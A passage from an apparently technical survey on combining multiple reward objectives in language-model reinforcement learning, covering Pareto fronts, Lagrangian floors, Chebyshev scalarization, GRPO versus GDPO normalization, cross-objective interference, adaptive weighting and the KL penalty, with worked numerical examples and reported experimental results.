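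Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a detailed version of this for systems with a finite number of situations and actions. The achievable averages form a solid with flat faces. Its corners come from deterministic policies, meaning ones that never randomize, and every Pareto-optimal corner is the best outcome for some set of positive weights. Mixtures of these policies give the points in between. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, likewise show that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomize, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic.

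Language models normally sample their responses, so they can randomize, which makes it less clear that the dents matter for them. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* nevertheless both present the dents as a limit on language model training. The first paper correctly points out that scores depend on a model's parameters in a highly non-convex way, but the resulting set of scores can still be convex. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an example. With a KL penalty, its problem is non-convex when written in terms of the policy but convex in terms of how often each action occurs. Each weight then has exactly one best policy, and varying the weight traces the whole front of penalized scores.

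Their proof assumes that training can set the probability of each action in each situation separately. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changing one response changes others, and training may end at a policy that is not the best available. The set of checkpoints a developer can reach might therefore have dents that the theory rules out. It is not known how often this happens in large models.

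Random choice also has a more practical weakness, because a model aligned half the time behaves differently from a moderately aligned one. Suppose A always gives safe advice about medicines, B gives original advice that ignores safety, and C gives advice that is somewhat cautious and somewhat original. Someone who asks the mixture of A and B about a dose gets one extreme or the other, never a compromise like C's. The average reward is a fair summary when good and bad responses offset each other, as they might for writing style, but a poor one when a single bad response can do serious harm.

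A fixed-weight sum can express a preference for responses that balance the two aims, but only if the developer includes a term that scores balance. Suppose every response from a policy has that policy's scores, and the developer adds a third term equal to the lower of the two. This term is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.45 for C. With weights of one third each, A and B both total 0.33 and C totals 0.45. Tossing a coin between A and B still gives 0.33, because the developer takes the lower score of each response before averaging. Shi and Knox defend linear rewards partly on this ground, citing an older argument by Ng and Russell that designers can put nonlinear relationships into the terms and still add the terms up.

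### Minimum levels and worst-off objectives

Other rules for combining objectives can select C without an extra term. The table shows what several rules select from the same three policies, first when the developer must pick one and then when random mixtures are allowed.

| Rule | One policy | Mixtures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, more weight on alignment | A | A |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | A or B (tied) | Any mixture of A and B (tied) |
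| Most novelty, with alignment at least 0.4 | C | 40% A, 60% B |
| Highest score on the worse objective | C | 50% A, 50% B |
| Alignment first, novelty only to break ties | A | A |

The third rule sets a floor for one objective and maximizes the other. B falls below the floor, and C offers more novelty than A, so the rule selects C. The rule suits a plan with floors because the developer states the level that alignment must reach and does not have to guess what a unit of alignment is worth. But a small change in the floor can change the result abruptly. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 rules out C and leaves only A.

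Training needs a reward, so developers usually turn the floor into one with a Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$. The policy maximizes

$$r_{\text{novelty}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{alignment}} - 0.4),$$

and the training program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. While average alignment is below 0.4, $\lambda$ rises. While it is above 0.4, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero. The amount subtracted, $0.4\lambda$, is the same for every response and does not affect which one scores best. What remains is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on novelty and $\lambda$ on alignment. The multiplier is therefore a weight that training finds for itself, given a floor. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists this technique, known as Lagrangian relaxation, among the ways researchers combine rewards for language models.

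The multiplier is a weight, so the method has the same limitation as any weighted sum. When $\lambda$ is below 1, B has the highest total. Alignment is then 0, so $\lambda$ rises. Once it passes 1, A has the highest total, alignment is 1, and $\lambda$ falls again. At 1, A and B tie at 0.6 while C gets 0.5. Training therefore swings between A and B and never settles on C, even though C is the right answer to the original problem when the developer must pick one policy. Over time, A and B average out to the 40:60 mixture in the table. That mixture meets the floor on average, but 60% of its responses have no alignment. If the run ended at an arbitrary moment, the final checkpoint could be close to either A or B.

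A floor on the average is different from a floor on each response. The Nemotron 3.5 Super reward described earlier is closer to a floor on each response, because one unrequested side effect caps the reward for the whole attempt. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* also suggests lexicographic objectives, which rank the aims and consider a lower one only when the higher ones are tied. This rule selects A in the table. It protects alignment completely, but exact ties are rare when scores are continuous, so the lower aim rarely affects the choice. A developer could soften the rule by treating all scores above some level as tied.

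The fourth rule in the table maximizes the lowest score across the objectives. That score is 0 for A and B and 0.45 for C, so C ranks highest of the three. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* applies the same idea to uncertainty. Each objective is performance under a different model of the world, and the best policy is the one with the highest worst-case performance.

Chebyshev scalarization (some papers spell it Tchebycheff) adds weights and targets to this rule. It selects the policy that minimizes

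$$\max_i \; w_i\,(z_i - V_i),$$

where $V_i$ is the policy's score on objective $i$ and $z_i$ is the best score that any policy achieves on it. Here both targets are 1. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.275 for C, so C wins. It goes on winning for any alignment weight between about 0.36 and 0.64.

If mixtures are allowed, an even mixture of A and B has a shortfall of only 0.25 and beats C under this rule too. The rule still has an advantage over a weighted sum, because its weights determine which mixture it selects. An alignment weight of 0.6 gives 60% A and 40% B, and a weight of 0.7 gives 70% A and 30% B. A weighted sum would give pure A in both cases. Qiu and colleagues find more generally that Chebyshev scalarization covers all Pareto-optimal policies, deterministic or random, and follows the developer's stated preferences more closely than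 a weighted sum.

One drawback is that the rule considers only the largest shortfall, so with equal weights, a policy at (0.45, 0.6) ties with C even though it is clearly better. The formula also has a sharp corner wherever the worst-off objective changes, which makes it awkward for methods that improve a policy in small steps. Qiu and colleagues analyze a smooth version that blends the shortfalls and is better at separating such near-ties.

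The worst-off rule can also be turned back into a weighted sum. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searches for the weights that minimize the highest total any policy can achieve. In the example, that total is the larger of $w$ and $1-w$, which is lowest, at 0.5, when the weights are equal. The even mixture's worse score is also 0.5. As with the Lagrange multiplier, the calculation produces the weights, so the developer does not have to supply them.

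These alternatives have had mixed results in practice. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine Chebyshev weights with a standard training method and bound the number of samples it needs. Their guarantee covers policies that no small change can improve on every objective at once, which is a weaker condition than Pareto optimality. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how several nonlinear combinations, including a smooth maximum and a method based on multiplying the objectives, failed with PPO. One attempted fix, replacing estimated values with observed returns, made the updates too noisy for PPO's clipping to control. Weighted sums remain attractive partly because the training algorithms were built for them.

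### Finding the weights

The simplest way to choose weights is to train a model at each of several settings, test them all and keep the one with the best profile. This sweep lets the developer judge actual outcomes, but the number of models to train rises quickly with the number of reward terms. If the weights sum to 1 and move in steps of 0.1, there are 11 settings for two terms, 66 for three and 286 for four.

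Evenly spaced weights also tend to give unevenly spaced outcomes. Suppose A, B and C are now three possible responses to one prompt, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the KL penalty is 0.05. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{R/0.05}$, a formula Jiang and colleagues use for this simple case.

| Weight on alignment | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average alignment |
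|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 93.6% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 99.3% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.00 |

The first step of 0.1 nearly doubles average alignment, and the second barely changes it. A sweep at these settings would miss every policy with an average alignment between 0.5 and 0.95. (The KL penalty also means that the policy sometimes gives response C, though less often than the better of A and B.)

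Jiang and colleagues correct the spacing during the sweep. Their method, SURF, trains briefly at evenly spaced weights, measures the distance between neighbouring outcomes, and moves the weights closer together where the outcomes are far apart. It then continues training from the existing models and repeats. On Deep Sea Treasure, a small game with a trade-off between treasure value and travel time, the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes was 17 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights and 1.45 times the smallest with SURF.

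They also tried SURF on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. One reward model scored the quality of the summary and another scored its faithfulness to the facts. The ratio of the largest gap to the smallest fell from 5.9 to 2.9. The 2.9 is very uncertain because it had a standard deviation of 5.4 across test batches of 64 prompts. A steadier measure of unevenness, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

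A developer can also ask people which trade-offs they would accept. Shi and Knox start with every possible set of weights and use each answer to rule some out. With two terms, the alignment weight $w$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The first question might be whether gaining 0.3 in alignment is worth losing 0.3 in novelty. A yes means $w$ is above 0.5. The next might be whether gaining 0.1 in alignment is worth losing 0.3 in novelty. A no means $w$ is below 0.75. Each question halves the remaining range, so seven questions narrow $w$ to within 0.01.

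With more terms, each answer cuts away one side of a many-dimensional region, and the method chooses questions that cut close to the region's centre. The number of questions is at most proportional to $n \log(nR/\epsilon)$, where $R$ here is the size of the starting region and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. The method generates the pairs of outcomes it asks about, so it does not need suitable examples in existing data. The paper covers only the procedure and its theory, and leaves its use with people to later work.

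The method assumes that a person's preferences fit some weighted sum and that every answer is right. Someone who prefers C to both A and B violates the first assumption, because preferring C to A requires $w$ to be below 0.45 and preferring C to B requires it to be above 0.55. Once the person chooses C over A, every remaining weight implies that B beats C, so the method would not ask about that pair. It would end with a precise weight and no evidence that the person prefers C to B. A mistaken answer would cause a similar error, because the method never restores weights it has ruled out. Showing people a few complete outcomes at the end, including compromises like C, would be an easy check.

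Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the procedure by giving a teacher the weights, asking which of two behaviours is better under them, and learning the reward terms from the answers. They then train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change them without retraining. In simulated energy management and highway driving, this did better than training on the true rewards. But the teacher must be able to judge what a weight of 0.6 implies for two behaviours, which is hard for a person.

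An older shortcut avoids training a model for each setting. Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, starts from one checkpoint and trains a separate model on each reward. It then averages their parameters. For two models with parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the merged model is

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_B,$$

where $\lambda$ is now the share given to the first model. Two training runs yield as many merged models as the developer cares to test. This differs from choosing between A and B at random, which gives exactly the average of their scores. Averaging parameters creates a new model whose scores may be better or worse than that average.

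Jiang and colleagues used Rewarded Soups as a baseline. In Deep Sea Treasure, the merged models were almost perfectly spaced but were not on the Pareto front. In the summarization test, their hypervolume was 0.75, compared with 3.76 for a sweep with evenly spaced weights and 4.03 for SURF. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of models covers, so it is higher when the scores are both good and varied. The summarization result comes from one small model, with training limited to a small set of added parameters, in a paper that proposes a competing method, so it does not show that merging fails in general. It does show that a developer has to test each merged model and cannot infer its profile from the two models that went into it.

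## Why a reward term's influence differs from its weight

A reward term's weight reflects how much the term matters to the developer. Its influence on the policy also depends on how much its scores vary among responses to the same prompt, because a GRPO update uses only the differences between those responses' rewards. A term that gives all of those responses the same score has no effect on the update, whatever its weight.

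### Weight times spread

Suppose a policy solves a hard mathematics problem 1% of the time. The developer gives correctness a weight of 1 and adds a length reward with a weight of 0.25, as a minor consideration. Each reward is either 1 or 0, and half the responses are short enough to earn the length reward. The standard deviation of such a binary reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of responses that earn it.

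| | Share of responses earning it | Standard deviation | Weight | Weight times standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Length | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The supposedly minor term has the larger pull. The reason is clearer when the GRPO advantage of a weighted sum is split into its terms:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\; z_{ik}.$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of term $k$ within the group, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and $z_{ik}$ is the number of standard deviations by which response $i$ exceeds the group's average on term $k$. All the terms share $\sigma_R$, so the product $w_k\sigma_k$ sets their relative influence. *Two is better than one* (2026) likewise states that adding two rewards before normalizing shrinks the one with less variation by exactly the ratio of their standard deviations.

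The figures in the table are averages over many groups, and individual groups look quite different. In a group of 16 responses, the chance that none is correct is $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%. The total reward in those groups is just 0.25 times the length reward, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.25. If half the responses are short, they get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, exactly as they would with a length weight of 1 or 0.01. Most of the remaining groups contain one correct response, and in these the pull of correctness is 0.24, well above the 0.125 for length. Training therefore pushes the policy steadily toward short responses and only occasionally, though strongly, toward correct ones.

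Multiplying every weight by ten leaves these advantages unchanged, because $w_k$ and $\sigma_R$ both grow tenfold. The original GRPO applies the KL penalty outside the advantage, so larger reward weights do not weaken the penalty as they would in a plain sum. A developer who wants a weaker penalty has to lower its coefficient.

A reward with a large scale can also dominate the shared denominator. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the one with the largest scale accounts for about 91% of the total variance, so it almost alone determines how large the group's advantages are. To fix this, the paper bases the denominator on correlations, which do not depend on scale. The numerator is unchanged, so the terms keep the same influence relative to one another within a group.

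When reward terms favor different responses, the denominator in GRPO's advantage, the standard deviation of the group's total rewards, can also become very small. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that this turns noise into large advantages. For example, a correct but long response might total 1.00 and a wrong but short one 0.98. In a group of two, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the totals had been 1 and 0.

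### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalizing before adding. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, computes a separate group advantage for each reward and then takes the weighted sum:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik} - \operatorname{mean}_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

A final step rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

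Their basic example has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so a response can total 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the advantages before the batch step. (Liu and colleagues divide by one less than the group size when computing the variance, hence 0.71 and not 1.)

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
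| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

When one of two responses earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning both. But GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. If one reward goes to the first two of three responses and the other goes to the third, every response totals 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. With equal weights, the two normalized rewards cancel exactly, so GDPO's advantages are also zero, although the paper offers this as a case where GDPO gives a signal and GRPO does not.

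*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that summing first makes any two sets of scores with the same total indistinguishable. It is debatable how much of a defect this is, because a developer who chose the weights as exchange rates has already declared such responses equally good and intended the sum to treat them alike.

GDPO changes the exchange rates between reward terms because it applies the weights to rewards measured in standard deviations rather than raw units. A point of correctness is therefore multiplied by $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of correctness across the responses to a prompt. This factor is about 4.1 when one response in 16 is right and 2 when half are. Giving rare successes more credit may well help training, but the exchange rates now vary from prompt to prompt, and the policy no longer maximizes the weighted total the developer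 specified.

The method also cannot create a signal where there is none. In the earlier example, 85% of groups still contain no correct answer, so their correctness rewards are all zero and remain zero after normalization. The method can also amplify noise when rewards barely vary. If a reward model scores all 16 responses to a prompt between 0.70 and 0.71, GDPO rescales these differences to a standard deviation of about 1, even if they are only noise. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator helps only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant. This amplification matters most for alignment terms, which often come from learned judges.

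Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool use. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,000 examples, with a reward from −3 to 3 for calling the right tools and a reward of 0 or 1 for correct format. The results are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Method | Tool-use accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
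| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

On a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. The 0% in the third row is striking because Ettinger and colleagues also left out the division by the standard deviation when they trained Olmo 3. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. Another possible reason is that the correctness reward has a much wider range than the format reward. When responses in a group tie on correctness, dividing by the standard deviation scales up their format differences, which otherwise stay small compared with the correctness differences in other groups.

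Two other papers support separate normalization. *Two is better than one* compared the two methods on another 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the same prompts, optimizer and random seeds. Accuracy stayed near its peak with separate normalization, but peaked early and drifted down when the rewards were summed before normalization. *LightningRL* (2026), which rewards a model for accuracy and for generating more tokens in parallel, reports that separate normalization left substantially fewer pairs of responses with nearly identical advantages.

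### Easy rewards and conditioned rewards

In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. A response earned 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Learning to stop early is much easier than learning to solve harder problems. The smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about the first 100 of its 500 updates, while its correctness score fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 updates.

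Even halving the weight on a length reward may do little to reduce its influence. Liu and colleagues lowered this weight when training DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, while keeping the correctness weight at 1, as a developer who cares more about correctness might do. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers on AIME, a competition mathematics test, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not reliably increase that share. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

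Once nearly every response is short enough, the length reward hardly varies, so its weight has almost no effect. A lower weight may delay that point but not prevent it. With GRPO, the length weight also cancels out in every group where the answers are all right or all wrong.

Changing the reward itself worked better. With a conditioned reward, a response gets credit for one quality only if it reaches a threshold on another. Here, a short response gets the length reward only if its answer is correct.

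| Response | Total, plain length reward | Total, conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

When the two rewards are simply added, a short wrong answer scores the same as a long correct one. Giving the length reward only to correct answers removes that tie. It also removes the length reward from groups with no correct answer, where it would otherwise determine the whole update. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B in percent, with both weights at 1. MATH is an easier set of competition problems.

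| | Before training | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 57.7 |
| AIME answers over the limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| MATH accuracy | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 93.2 | 93.9 |
| MATH answers over the limit | 26.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With GDPO, conditioning raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while over-length answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The plain reward had kept answers short but lowered accuracy on hard problems, which often need more than 4,000 tokens. On MATH, where most answers were already short, accuracy did not change. The AIME gain amounts to between one and two questions, since the test has only 30, although Liu and colleagues averaged 16 responses to each. With the conditioned reward, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 also steadily increased the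 share of long answers on both tests, as a developer would expect.

Another experiment on code added a third reward, for programs that run without errors. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, adding this reward to GDPO cut the share of faulty programs from 13.2% to 2.5% and left the share of tests passed almost unchanged, from 65.8% to 65.6%. With the same three rewards, GRPO passed as many tests as GDPO but produced slightly more faulty programs and more over-length ones.

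In stage 4 of the worked plan, a developer could use the same method to count helpfulness only when the safe-behaviour score passes a threshold. A helpful but dangerous answer would then receive no helpfulness reward. However, the threshold makes training depend more on the safety judge, because a safe response misjudged as unsafe would lose both rewards.

### When an objective falls despite its weight

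A reward term can have a positive weight and a sizeable spread and still get worse during training. Lu and Jiang, in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference: training improves some objectives while others decline. They derive a rule, the covariance law, that predicts the direction of each objective in a small update. For one prompt, the change in the average score on objective $m$ is approximately

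$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, R),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update and $R$ is the total reward. The covariance is positive if responses with a high total also tend to score high on the objective, and negative if they tend to score low. With many prompts, the covariances are averaged. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, R) = w_m \operatorname{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} w_j \operatorname{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

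The objective's own part is never negative. The part from the other objectives can be, and if it is large enough the objective falls.

In the following example, a policy gives five responses with equal probability, and alignment and novelty each have a weight of 0.5. With $\eta = 1$, the update multiplies each response's probability by $e^R$ and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Response | Alignment | Novelty | Total | Probability before | Probability after |
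|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 20% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 20% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 20% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 20% | 23.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 20% | 19.9% |

The average total rises from 0.550 to 0.557 and average novelty from 0.400 to 0.420, but average alignment falls from 0.700 to 0.695. The variance of alignment is 0.02 and its covariance with novelty is −0.03, so the law predicts a change of 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.03 = −0.005, which matches the observed drop. The update favours response 4, whose high novelty outweighs its modest alignment. Repeating the update lowers average alignment further as long as the total still favours that response. If the weights sum to 1, average alignment rises only when its weight is above 0.6.

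Normalizing each reward separately would make alignment rise here. Novelty varies nearly twice as much as alignment, so equal weights after normalization act like weights of about 0.65 for alignment and 0.35 for novelty on the raw scores. With two equally weighted rewards, separate normalization never gives either one a negative covariance with the combined score within a prompt, because no correlation is below −1. With three rewards, the covariance can be negative for one of them because the other two can together outweigh it.

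To see how common interference is, Lu and Jiang trained nine open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on tasks including mathematics, coding and summarization. They compared nine established ways of combining rewards, including equal fixed weights, Lagrange multipliers and Chebyshev scalarization. They counted interference when an objective fell from its peak by more than random variation and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improved.

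One study rewarded accuracy, conciseness and clarity on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The clarity rule checked for a final answer and visible steps. The study tested ten methods, including one of its own, on three models, for a total of 30 runs. Interference appeared in 19 runs, and accuracy suffered each time. Eighteen of these runs were on two Qwen2.5 models. The third model, from the later Qwen3 family, showed interference in only one run, which used equal fixed weights. Switching to GRPO gave a similar pattern, with interference in 21 of 30 runs.

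Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each objective alone. Each accuracy figure below is the mean of the last five tests in each of three runs.

| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 113 |

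With the accuracy reward alone, the score fell 0.059 from its peak. With all three rewards, it fell 0.141 from a lower peak, so most of the loss came from combining them. The conciseness reward explains much of this. It equals 1 if a response is shorter than the running average length of all earlier training responses. As responses get shorter, the average falls, and the policy has to write even less to keep getting the reward.

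Other tasks showed the same effect. On a set of short programming problems, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their faithfulness score rose because a few words copied from the reference summary contain nothing false, but their coverage of the content fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Among larger models, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 in a run with changing weights, though Qwen3-8B improved on all its objectives.

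The covariance law explains only some of these declines. In a test of instruction-following, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts. It was the only objective to end below its starting value, apart from conciseness, which started at its maximum. But helpfulness fell by only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. Mathematics accuracy and summary coverage fell much more, even though fewer than 2% of prompts had a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law describing a single small step, not a whole run. The law also does not account for all prompts sharing the same parameters, and neither does Jiang and colleagues' proof about convex fronts.

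A separate theory seeks to explain why training harms some models but not others. Under this theory, training is more likely to reach a high total reward if the model already gives the best response a substantial probability, if that response clearly earns a high total reward, and if the changes that favour its individual tokens reinforce one another. The third assumption is strong and depends on the model. Even when it holds, the theory covers only the total reward, which can rise while one of its terms falls.

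### Weights that change during training

If fixed weights let an easy objective dominate, a developer could adjust the weights during training. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, tracks each objective's covariance with the training signal and raises an objective's weight when its covariance drops below a target. It never lowers a weight, but raising one shrinks the others' shares of the total.

COVER's benefit depended on the target. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest target for accuracy raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. A lower target, within the covariance's normal range, gave no improvement. The covariance never reached the highest target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total, in effect gradually shifting priority toward accuracy. COVER did not prevent the summaries from collapsing, because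 the collapse happened too quickly for the weights to adjust in time.

An earlier paper by Lu, Wang and colleagues, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, introduced two other methods for adapting weights. Part of their motivation was the convexity limit on fixed weights. They also found that objectives stop improving at different times. When they trained a model on conciseness alone, its responses were shortest after about 165 updates, while clarity alone took more than 240 updates to stop improving. (STAGE, which a later section describes, also adapts its weights.)

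The hypervolume-guided method keeps the developer's weights and scales the whole reward. After each update the program tests the new checkpoint and measures how much hypervolume it adds to the Pareto front found so far. It then multiplies the next batch of rewards by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV}),$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ is the added hypervolume. The factor is 0.5 if the checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 if it adds a lot.

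The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With GRPO and extra weight on accuracy, the method raised average accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and cut the average response from 701 tokens to 619. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825. Much of the change in both cases could be ordinary variation between runs, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same factor leaves GRPO's normalized advantages unchanged. The method can therefore make little difference unless something in the reward, such as a KL penalty, stays unscaled.

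With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, the hypervolume-guided method beat fixed weights on all three measures in two of three settings. But identical runs varied so much in speed that Lu, Wang and colleagues ran each setting three times and reported only the fastest run.

The gradient-based method changes the weights themselves and does not use any stated preferences. For each objective, the program computes a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that objective fastest. It then updates the weights:

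$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\!\Big(c\; g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k\Big),$$

and rescales them to sum to 1. The constant $c$ controls the speed. The dot product is large if the objective still has a steep gradient and if improving it would also improve the others. In the experiments, the weight on conciseness fell quickly from one third to about 0.2, with most of the difference going to accuracy.

The table shows the GRPO results, averaged over the checkpoints on each run's Pareto front.

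| Weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed at one third each | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed at 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

The gradient-based run had the shortest responses, even though its final weight on conciseness was lower than in any of the fixed settings. It also took fewer updates to reach its Pareto front, averaging 62.6 compared with 71.5. With REINFORCE, the method reached an accuracy of 0.802, compared with 0.764 for the best fixed weights.

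The advantage under GRPO is less certain than it looks in the table, because these runs used a decaying learning rate and almost no clipping. In the hypervolume experiment, which used a constant learning rate and ordinary clipping, fixed weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 gave an accuracy of 0.837, a length of 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.970, nearly matching the gradient-based result. Training settings apparently affected the results about as much as the weighting method did.

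Lu, Wang and colleagues also report limited gains on two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy consistently fell as responses got shorter. In the later comparison by Lu and Jiang, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached practically the same final accuracy with changing weights (0.361) as with equal fixed weights (0.359).

With the gradient-based method, the developer also loses control over priorities. The method raises the weight of objectives that are easy to improve together, which may not be the ones that matter most. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (−1, 1) for safe refusal. Their sum is (2, 1), and their dot products with that sum are 4, 2 and −1. With $c = 0.1$, a single update changes the weights from one third each to 0.41 for accuracy, 0.34 for clarity and 0.25 for safe refusal, which loses weight because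 it conflicts with the other two.

A Lagrange multiplier would do the opposite whenever refusals fell below their floor. A developer following the worked plan could therefore use gradient-based weights for the other rewards and keep using a multiplier for safe refusal.

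## Trading stability against novelty

The worked plan subtracts a KL penalty in both of its reinforcement learning stages to keep the policy close to a reference model. A novelty term works against this penalty when it rewards responses that the reference model rarely gives. But the penalty can also preserve variety, because a reference model often gives more varied responses than the policy trained from it with reinforcement learning.

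### What the KL penalty does

For one prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the policy's probability of giving response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two models agree on every response. Training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. The policy that does so best is

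$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose three responses have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying each probability by $e^r$ gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739. Dividing each of these by their sum, 2.154, gives the fourth column.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | Best policy, $\beta = 0.5$ | Best policy, $\beta = 0.1$ |
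|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | under 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | under 0.01 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | over 0.99 |

With $\beta = 1$, a policy that always gave response 3 would get a reward of 2 and a divergence of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The policy in the table gets an average reward of only 1.06, but its divergence is 0.30, so its total is 0.77.

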